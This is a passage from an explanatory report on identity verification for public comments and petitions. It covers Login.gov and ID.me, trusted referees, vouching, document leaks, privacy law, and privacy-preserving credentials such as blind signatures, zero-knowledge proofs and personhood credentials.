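The U.S. Small Business Administration told GAO that 30% to 40% of its users failed while creating a Login.gov account, and that the choice of login methods could confuse them. In the process GAO describes, people create an account before proving their identity, so many of these users may have given up or failed before showing a document. Testifying to Congress for GAO in July, Cruz Cain (2026) said in *Identity Verification* that GSA still had not agreed with agencies on when it would fix the technical problems they had reported,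 including high failure rates.

A high failure rate doesn't prove that a check is secure, either. Cruz Cain also cited a May 2025 contract notice in which GSA disclosed that fraudulent accounts had passed Login.gov's IAL2 checks.

None of these figures is a wrongful rejection rate, because the people who failed include impostors, people who lost their connection, and people who decided that the service wasn't worth the effort. An office can learn more from its own service by counting how many people start and finish each step and calling a sample of those who stopped. If most of them stopped at the document photo, clearer instructions or a different vendor may help, but those changes won't help people who stopped at the first screen because it asked for a Social Security number.

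### ID.me and the tax agency

In late 2021, the IRS began sending people who wanted online accounts to ID.me, a private company that compared a selfie with an identity document. The IRS planned to make ID.me the only way to log in by summer 2022. Lawmakers and advocacy groups objected, mainly to the collection of face images, and in February 2022 the IRS said it would move away from face recognition. Later that month, it let people choose a live video interview with an ID.me agent instead of the selfie.

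The change was smaller than the announcement suggested. Government Executive's *IRS won't add Login.gov without changes* (2023) reports that the IRS had planned to add Login.gov as an alternative but never did, and took back all but $240,000 of a $22.6 million contract. People who didn't want their faces scanned could talk to an agent instead, but still had to deal with the same company.

The IRS now offers both services. FedScoop's *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire from top Senate* (2026) reports that in January the agency also awarded ID.me a contract worth more than $1 billion without competition. In October, the Treasury began requiring ID.me on TreasuryDirect, the only website where people can buy and redeem US savings bonds. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked for a delay until after the 2027 tax filing deadline, arguing that most holders are older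 and may find the change difficult. ID.me says it has done better than its competitors on access and fraud.

Neither side in that dispute has published the share of bondholders over 70 who complete the check, which would help settle it. A second provider helps people whose documents or records the first can't handle, but it does little for someone without a smartphone. The most useful alternatives therefore let people prove their identity through a person, at a counter or by letter.

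### Trusted referees

A trusted referee is a trained official who can pass someone the automated process has rejected. If an applicant has just moved and their new address doesn't match the records, the referee can examine other documents that support the move. NIST recommends referees at IAL1 and IAL2 but does not require them. Providers that use them must tell the public how to reach one.

In 2021, when many US states used ID.me to check people claiming unemployment benefits, the company offered video calls with referees. Its face recognition failed to identify 10% to 15% of users, who had to wait for a call. According to the privacy group EPIC, two House committees found that ID.me had claimed a two-hour wait when the average was more than four hours in most of the states using it. The company had also stopped letting people book appointments. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the House Oversight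 Committee, said removing such accommodations had made referees harder to reach.

Technical.ly reports that in April 2021 people in North Dakota waited nearly ten hours on average for a referee, while people in New Jersey waited about six minutes. New Jersey also used another company that checked people in person, which probably shortened the queue, although the two states differed in other ways too. The figures reflect demand for referees, but they don't measure how many people the referees passed or how many of those were impostors.

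Impostors can also try to deceive referees. An impostor who expects the liveness check to catch him can fail it on purpose and try his face swap on a referee, who may be easier to fool. NIST requires referees to be trained to compare faces, including those of look-alikes such as relatives and twins. It also requires a record of why each case went to a referee. If later disputes are concentrated in those cases, impostors are probably using this route.

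The main burden is staff time. If 154 of 1,000 speakers fail the automated check and each call takes 15 minutes, the city needs about 39 hours of referees' time. That is manageable over two weeks, but if everyone calls the day before the hearing, the city needs five referees working all day. It can avoid most of this rush by opening registration early and letting people book a time.

### People who vouch for an applicant

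NIST also recommends letting another person, called an applicant reference, vouch for an applicant. A shelter worker could confirm that a man with no identity card is who he says he is, or that he is homeless. The provider must check the shelter worker's identity to at least the level the applicant needs, record the relationship, and explain the possible legal consequences of a false statement. Providers that check children's identities must accept references for them.

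There seem to be no published results on vouching in online identity proofing, but elections have long used it. About 120,000 Canadian voters relied on it in the 2011 federal election. A review for Elections Canada found that poll workers often made procedural mistakes in these cases, such as leaving records incomplete. Vouching helps many people take part, but it depends on staff doing unfamiliar paperwork correctly.

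One dishonest person could vouch for many invented ones, but limiting how many people each person can vouch for contains this abuse. Canada lets a voter vouch for one other person, and Minnesota lets a registered voter vouch for the residence of up to eight people. With a limit of one, 1,000 false signatures on a petition would require 1,000 accomplices who had all proved their own identities. The limit can be higher for shelters and care homes, where one employee may know dozens of eligible residents, as long as the office checks with the institution.

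Vouching costs the office little but burdens the applicant, who has to find someone with good documents who is willing to spend time on an identity check. This can be hard, because people with few documents often know others in the same position. Vouching also gives the person who vouches some power over the applicant, which is a reason not to let a landlord vouch for a tenant who wants to speak about housing.

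### Post offices

Login.gov lets people finish their identity check at a post office. According to GAO, an applicant enters her details online, prints or downloads a barcode, and takes it and her identity card to a clerk. The clerk checks her face against the photo, and her name and address against those she entered. The barcode is valid for 30 days.

This helps people who can't take a usable photo of their card or don't want to photograph their face. It does less for people with few documents or records, because the route GAO describes still requires an unexpired state identity card, a Social Security number and a phone number. The online record checks also come first, so someone whose details don't match may never get a barcode. Login.gov's *Program Roadmap* (2026) mentions a limited release of a new in-person process and lists alternative routes for people who are hard to verify.

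Deepfakes don't work in an in-person identity check, and an impostor has to appear in person for every identity he wants to steal. A forged licence with the impostor's own photo might still fool a clerk who checks it by eye. The burden falls mostly on the applicant, who may need a car and an hour off work. A city could reduce it by training librarians to do the same check at library branches.

### Mailed codes and paper

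A mailed code needs no camera and costs an office little more than postage, but it is slow and a relative can intercept it. It also works poorly for people who have moved, because a code that ties someone to a licence has to go to the address on it. About one US citizen in nine has a licence with an old address. Their letters would go to whoever lives there now, unless the provider noticed the mismatch. Someone without a fixed address needs a shelter or a friend to receive the letter.

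People can take part by mail or telephone without an online account. British claimants who don't verify their identity online still have to prove it another way, which shows that a large public service can run mainly on other routes, though at a cost. For a comment on a rezoning plan, a letter with a name and address is no weaker as evidence of identity than an online form that doesn't verify names. Mailing letters also costs a fraudster more per comment than submitting forms, although a well-funded campaign can afford it. The clerk has to open and scan each letter, and may need to set an earlier deadline for letters so the council has time to read them.

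For sworn testimony or a petition that can force a ballot vote, paper shouldn't be an easy way around a strict online check. The office can match petition signatures with the voter roll, as it would for any paper petition, or invite a witness to speak in the council chamber and show identification at the door. It should print these options on the same notice as the web address, because a resident who learns of them only after three failed selfie checks may have missed the hearing.

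## Limiting what an identity check reveals

Identity checks also reduce the privacy of the people who pass them. To speak for three minutes about a rezoning plan, Helen Brandt may have to hand over pictures of her licence and her face, and the city may then store her name beside her opinion. An office can limit this by collecting less data and deleting it sooner. It can also use cryptography that shows someone is a resident who has not yet signed a petition, without showing which resident. The cryptography works, but the digital wallets EU countries are introducing don't use most of it yet.

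### What each check leaves behind

| Check | What remains afterwards | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed document | Images with the licence number, address, birth date and portrait | The identity provider, and sometimes its document vendor |
| Selfie and face match | The selfie or video, and often a face template | The provider or its face-matching vendor |
| Video call with an agent or notary | A recording of the face, the voice and the room | The provider, notary or platform |
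| Mailed or texted code | An address or phone number, and the time of use | The provider |
| Signed digital credential | The details shared, the issuer's signature and the phone's public key | The provider or the office |
| Login | Which service the person used, and when | The provider |
| Comment, signature or testimony | A name beside a political opinion | The office, and often the public |

Civic services differ from banks in the last two rows. If Brandt's landlord is behind the rezoning, a record that she spoke against it could hurt her more than a leaked account number. The provider knows that she logged in to the rezoning page but not what she said there, and the council, which has her comments, doesn't need her licence. The office can keep these records separate by asking the provider for a yes-or-no answer and storing only that answer from the check.

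The campaign group Privacy International argues in *Voter Disenfranchisement* (2026) that voter ID rules make authorities collect data they may not otherwise need, and that the growing use of technology and data in elections can discourage people from taking part.

### Leaks of identity documents

In October 2025, the chat service Discord said about 70,000 users may have had their government ID photos exposed. According to PC Gamer's *Discord says 70,000 age verification ID photos may have been leaked*, an outside customer support company held the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. People usually appeal after an automated check gets something wrong, so those who needed the fallback gave up the most sensitive data. Biometric Update's *Discord partners manual age verification data breach includes selfies* points out that no age-check law anywhere required keeping the images.

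The dating-safety app Tea had a similar leak in July 2025. Its spokesperson confirmed that intruders had taken about 72,000 images, including verification selfies, photos of ID and screenshots, and that somebody had posted them on the message board 4chan. *Spilling the tea on ID risk*, an article by the law firm Kennedys, reports the company's claim that the data came only from people who had signed up before February 2024. If so, the company had kept the images for at least 17 months after they had served their purpose.

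In a larger but less certain case, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported in September 2026 that a criminal service was selling scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driver's licences. The site's author, Brian Krebs, found his own licence there and those of nine friends and relatives who had all travelled on or near the dates stamped on their scans. The FBI opened an investigation into an apparent breach at idscan.net, which scans licences for businesses such as car rental firms. The company said it was investigating but had not confirmed a breach.

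Leaked scans also weaken later identity checks. A thief who buys Brandt's scan gets her portrait to use in a face swap and all the details he needs to forge a licence. Some of the stolen records included infrared and ultraviolet images of the card.

Deleting images early is an inexpensive way to limit how many a thief can steal. Suppose a city checks 5,000 speakers a year, spread evenly. If its provider keeps each speaker's images for three years, a thief could take 15,000 sets at once. If the provider deletes them after seven days, the thief could take about 96 (5,000 × 7 ÷ 365).

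### Anonymous speech in US law

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and the state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. The Court called anonymous pamphleteering "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a proposal discussed below, quotes this passage.

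The ruling protects Brandt if she leaves unsigned leaflets on her neighbours' doorsteps. Whether it requires a city to accept unsigned comments is less clear, since McIntyre was addressing voters, not filing something with the government. But the ruling's reasoning still counts against requiring every commenter to give a name, particularly when staff are supposed to judge comments on their content.

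Signing a petition that can force a public vote has a legal effect. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the US Supreme Court held eight to one that states may generally publish the names of people who sign such petitions, partly because publication helps expose fraud. The Court left room for exceptions if signers can show a reasonable probability that publication would lead to threats, harassment or reprisals.

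A city can verify that a commenter lives there without publishing her name, for example by attributing her comment to "a resident of the Mill Street area". It should first find out whether its public records law would require it to release the name to anyone who asks.

### Biometric data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to biometric data used to identify someone and to data that reveals political opinions. An organisation may process either kind only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A stored selfie does not automatically count as biometric data, but it does once software turns it into a template to identify the person. Consent must be freely given, which the regulation treats as doubtful when a public authority asks for it, because people may feel unable to refuse. A European city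 that relies on consent for face checks should therefore offer an equally usable alternative.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, requires companies to explain in writing why they are collecting a face scan and for how long, and to get the person's written release. They must destroy the scan once it has served its purpose, and no later than three years after the person's last contact with them. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company.

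The Illinois law does not apply to state and local governments, or to contractors working for them. A company that scans Brandt's face for a bank could face a lawsuit, but it might not if it did so for an Illinois city council. To hold the company to the same duties, the city would have to write them into its contract.

NIST's guidelines apply to every provider that claims to meet them. Temoshok and colleagues distinguish what providers must do from what they should do:

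| Subject | Required | Only recommended, or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Process no more than the check, fraud control and the office's decision need | |
| Notice | Tell applicants why the provider wants each detail, whether it is voluntary and what the provider will store | |
| Consent to biometrics | Get explicit, informed consent and keep a record of it | |
| Retention of biometrics | Publish a default period | The length of the period |
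| Deletion of biometrics | Publish a process, and justify any refusal to delete on request | Deleting on request |

A provider could publish a retention period of ten years and still comply, so an office's contract needs to set a limit in days. Providers must also assess their service's privacy risks and give a summary to the offices that use it. An office should look at how the summary covers fraud checks, because NIST encourages providers to recognise applicants' devices and analyse their behaviour, which creates records applicants may never notice.

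### Do real names change what people say?

Apart from any worry about impostors, some officials want people to use real names because they expect them to behave better. From July 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post, although users could still appear under a nickname. In *Real Name Verification Law on the Internet* (2011), Daegon Cho compared posts on a leading Korean discussion forum before and after the change. Participation fell at first but later recovered, and abusive language declined. Because the study followed one forum over time, other events might explain part of the change.

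The law also led websites to build up large stores of identity data. In July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in August 2012. It found no clear evidence that the law had reduced illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

A study of American news comments suggests that public real names may add little to the quality of discussion. In *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (2021), Moore, Fredheim and colleagues analysed about 45 million comments on the Huffington Post. The site first allowed throwaway accounts, then required verified accounts but allowed pseudonyms, and finally moved comments to Facebook, where real names appeared. Language complexity, which the researchers used as a rough measure of quality, rose when users got stable pseudonyms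 and fell after the move to real names. The move to Facebook may also have brought in different commenters, so real names may not fully explain the fall.

The evidence closest to civic participation comes from petitions. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) examined 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German platform where signers could choose to hide their names. Commenters who showed their names were more aggressive than those who didn't. Because people chose whether to show their names, the angriest may have been the most willing to do so. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that anonymity is the main cause of abuse.

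None of these studies could count the people, such as tenants, who would have spoken anonymously but stayed silent out of fear. The evidence gives a council little reason to publish names to improve civility, and some reason to think stable pseudonyms would work at least as well.

### Separating the check from the opinion

Suppose Brandt's city wants to count each resident once on a petition without storing their names with it. The simplest method divides the work between the petition site and a registrar, which could be the county election office. Brandt proves her identity and address to the registrar. The registrar combines her record number, the petition's number and a secret key into a code, and sends the petition site "resident, code 8f2c…". The site checks that the code is new and adds one signature. Her code for the next petition will be different, so the site cannot build a history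 of her opinions.

This protects Brandt against leaks at the petition site, but not against the registrar, which knows that she signed and can recalculate her code at any time. Her privacy therefore depends on the two bodies never comparing records, and a court order or a new mayor could change that.

#### Tokens that the issuer cannot recognise

A blind signature removes that dependence. The registrar signs a random number without seeing it, a bit like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. The city could use one like this:

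1. The registrar publishes a separate signing key for each petition.
2. Brandt's phone picks a random number for the petition, disguises it and sends it to the registrar with proof of her identity.
3. The registrar records that she has had her one token for this petition, and signs the disguised number.
4. Her phone removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
5. When she signs the petition, her phone sends the number and the signature. The site checks them with the registrar's public key, confirms that nobody has used the number before, and counts her.

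The arithmetic works even with tiny, insecure numbers, though real keys are hundreds of digits long. Suppose anyone can check a signature by cubing it and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, and the registrar signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and taking the same remainder. Brandt's number is 5 and her secret disguise is 2. She calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder, 7. The registrar signs 7 and gets 28. Brandt divides 28 by 2 to get 14, a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The registrar saw only 7 and 28, while the site sees only 5 and 14. A different disguise would have turned a different number into 7, so the registrar cannot work out which token is hers.

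Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes a similar design for websites that want to admit only visitors a person vouches for. A person would show an EU wallet to one issuer and receive a limited stock of blind tokens to spend at any participating site. His analysis identifies several ways in which privacy could still leak:

- If Brandt collects a token at 7:01 and a signature arrives at 7:02, the timing suggests that it is hers. Collecting tokens well in advance hides this.
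- A dishonest issuer could sign each person's token with a different key, which would then identify them. Phones can prevent this by accepting only the key in a public list.
- The site still sees the visitor's network address, unless she hides it.

A city also can't correct its count later. If 50 impostors get tokens, nobody can pick out their signatures, as with fraudulent votes in a secret ballot. The registrar's initial check therefore matters more.

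#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Brandt wants to convince a colour-blind clerk that two cards, one red and one green, have different colours, without revealing which is which. The clerk holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Brandt says whether he swapped them. If the cards were identical, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million (1 ÷ 2²⁰). After 20 correct answers, the clerk is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which card is red.

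Adler and colleagues describe how the same idea could work for credentials. When Brandt enrolls, the registrar adds her public key to a list, and only her phone holds the matching private key. To sign a petition, her phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one. It also computes a nullifier, a number derived from her credential and the name of the petition. If she tries to sign again, her phone can only produce the same nullifier, and the site rejects it. Her nullifier for another petition is different, and nobody can match the two.

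| Method | What the registrar learns | What the petition site learns | What they learn by comparing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary login | That Brandt used the site | Her name and opinion | Nothing new, because the site has her name |
| Registrar's code | That Brandt signed | That a resident signed once | Which signature is hers |
| Blind token | That Brandt collected a token | That somebody with a valid token signed | At most a guess from the timing |
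| Zero-knowledge proof with nullifier | That Brandt enrolled | That somebody on the list signed once | Nothing, apart from clues such as her network address |

### The argument over the EU wallet

EU law says the digital identity wallet's technical framework must not let issuers obtain data that allows them to track how people use their credentials. Many cryptographers say the current design breaks this rule. A wallet can hide Brandt's birth date, but it still has to show the issuer's signature, a long number unique to her credential that identifies her as reliably as a serial number would.

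The designers' main answer is batch issuance, in which the issuer gives each wallet many copies of the credential, each with its own signature, and the wallet shows each copy once. Two offices that compare records then see unrelated signatures. But the issuer made all the copies, and *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) points out that if an office passes it a signature, it can still look up whose it is. A 2025 slide deck published by the IACR, an international association of cryptographers, describes this as impossible to prevent with ordinary signatures.

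Separate copies also make it harder to tell whether two credentials belong to the same person. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) describes pooling attacks, in which people combine their credentials to pass a check. For example, an office might receive one person's identity credential and another's proof of residence. According to the paper, the wallet's framework has no explicit mechanism to prevent this while keeping presentations unlinkable.

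Flamini and colleagues give two reasons why the designers have not adopted zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs are not among the approved cryptographic methods that the wallet's national identity credential must use, and the secure hardware in phones doesn't support them. The designers also focused first on uses such as opening a bank account, where customers have to reveal their identity anyway.

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle. Flamini and colleagues roughly estimate that a proof that works with the signatures issuers already use takes about 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes. One based on BBS, a signature method designed for this purpose, would take about 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte if phones' secure hardware supported it. They say the remaining work is mainly standardisation, but they design such systems and so have reason to be optimistic.

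The European Commission has responded with two specifications for zero-knowledge proofs, but neither covers pseudonyms, which a petition would need to count each person only once. Porcelli reports that the Commission's reference software includes one of the specified methods as an option, but that the reference wallet app doesn't switch it on. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) finds that version 2.8.0 of the wallet's framework keeps zero-knowledge proofs in scope without choosing a scheme.

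In its *Response to ARF Discussion topics*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) asked the designers to separate uses in which people must identify themselves from uses in which they must not. Comments and most petitions belong in the second group, and a wallet that treated them like a bank application would reveal too much.

Until that changes, an office that accepts EU wallets should assume that the issuing state could trace a presentation if it got hold of the office's records. The office can reduce the risk by checking the signature, storing only the result and deleting the rest. This protects people against later leaks and later governments, but they still have to trust the office to do it.

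### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues at OpenAI, Microsoft, Oxford and other institutions propose a personhood credential that combines these techniques. An issuer gives each person at most one. The holder can then prove to any service that she is a real person, using a different pseudonym for each service, and nobody can link her pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. The design relies on AI being unable to turn up in person or break strong cryptography.

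The group says governments could promote the use of credentials for public comments. In the net neutrality case, the student's 7.7 million invented people would have had no credentials. The broadband industry's campaign could not have used real people's names without also using those people's phones. Staff could then have reported how many distinct people supported each side without holding their names.

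For a local petition, a credential also has to show that the signer lives in the area. Adler and colleagues suggest combining it with other credentials that prove such facts. A county registrar could instead issue a credential only to residents.

#### Power over who counts as a person

An issuer that can refuse or withdraw credentials can silence people. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government might use this power to suppress dissent. They recommend several competing issuers, along with audits and democratic oversight. However, having several issuers makes the count of participants less exact. If a petition site accepts three issuers and each gives a person one credential, 10,000 signatures could come from as few as 3,334 people.

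Ordinary users also disagree about who should issue these credentials. In *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of what people want from them, some participants preferred the government as the single issuer, while others wanted several issuers to share power. The proposal's backers also have interests to consider. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company behind World ID, which issues a similar credential after scanning people's irises. Adler and colleagues disclose this and say they do not endorse any particular system.

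#### Lending and selling

A credential shows that a person vouches for an action, but not that she performed it herself. Brandt could let an AI agent write her comment, or sell her signature to a lobbyist. Porcelli concedes that his system cannot distinguish a rented token from one that its owner lent to her own software. Idena, an earlier system that tested whether its users were human, had the same problem when people rented out their accounts.

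Adler and colleagues reply that limits still help, because a buyer needs a new seller for each extra identity. They also suggest making credentials expire soon, so that stolen ones are useful only briefly. Their argument is stronger for large campaigns than for small ones. If people sold their signatures for $5, a million would cost $5 million, but the 10,000 that a British petition needs for a government response would cost only $50,000.

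Limiting each person to one pseudonym per service also depends on wallets that enforce the limit. Porcelli notes that an EU wallet must let its user hold several pseudonyms at one service and delete them, so a person could delete one and return under another. Cryptographers have worked on alternatives, and *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat, 2025) examines how pseudonyms for the EU wallet could work. But no released wallet yet enforces the limit.

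#### People left out

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people worldwide have no official identity document. Issuers could use other evidence, such as biometrics or vouching by people who already hold credentials. But many civil liberties groups object to biometrics, and issuers that rely on vouching have trouble ruling out that a person has enrolled twice through different friends. Adler and colleagues also worry that readers will dismiss comments from people without credentials.

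Adler and colleagues say the risk is smaller if credentials are optional. A council can apply this by using credentials only to calculate the totals it cites, and reading every comment the same way. It should also report how many comments came without a credential, so that nobody mistakes the verified count for all public opinion.

#### When the office needs a name

A personhood credential can't show that the woman on the screen is Helen Brandt. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that an impostor could hold a valid credential of her own and still pretend to be someone else. A service could suspend her only if it caught her, and with no name on file it couldn't send the real Brandt a notice.

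Sworn testimony, a power of attorney and a ballot therefore still require proof of a particular identity. The office can protect the person's privacy by limiting who learns that identity and how long they keep the record. The notary, for example, needs Brandt's name but not a permanent copy of her face template.
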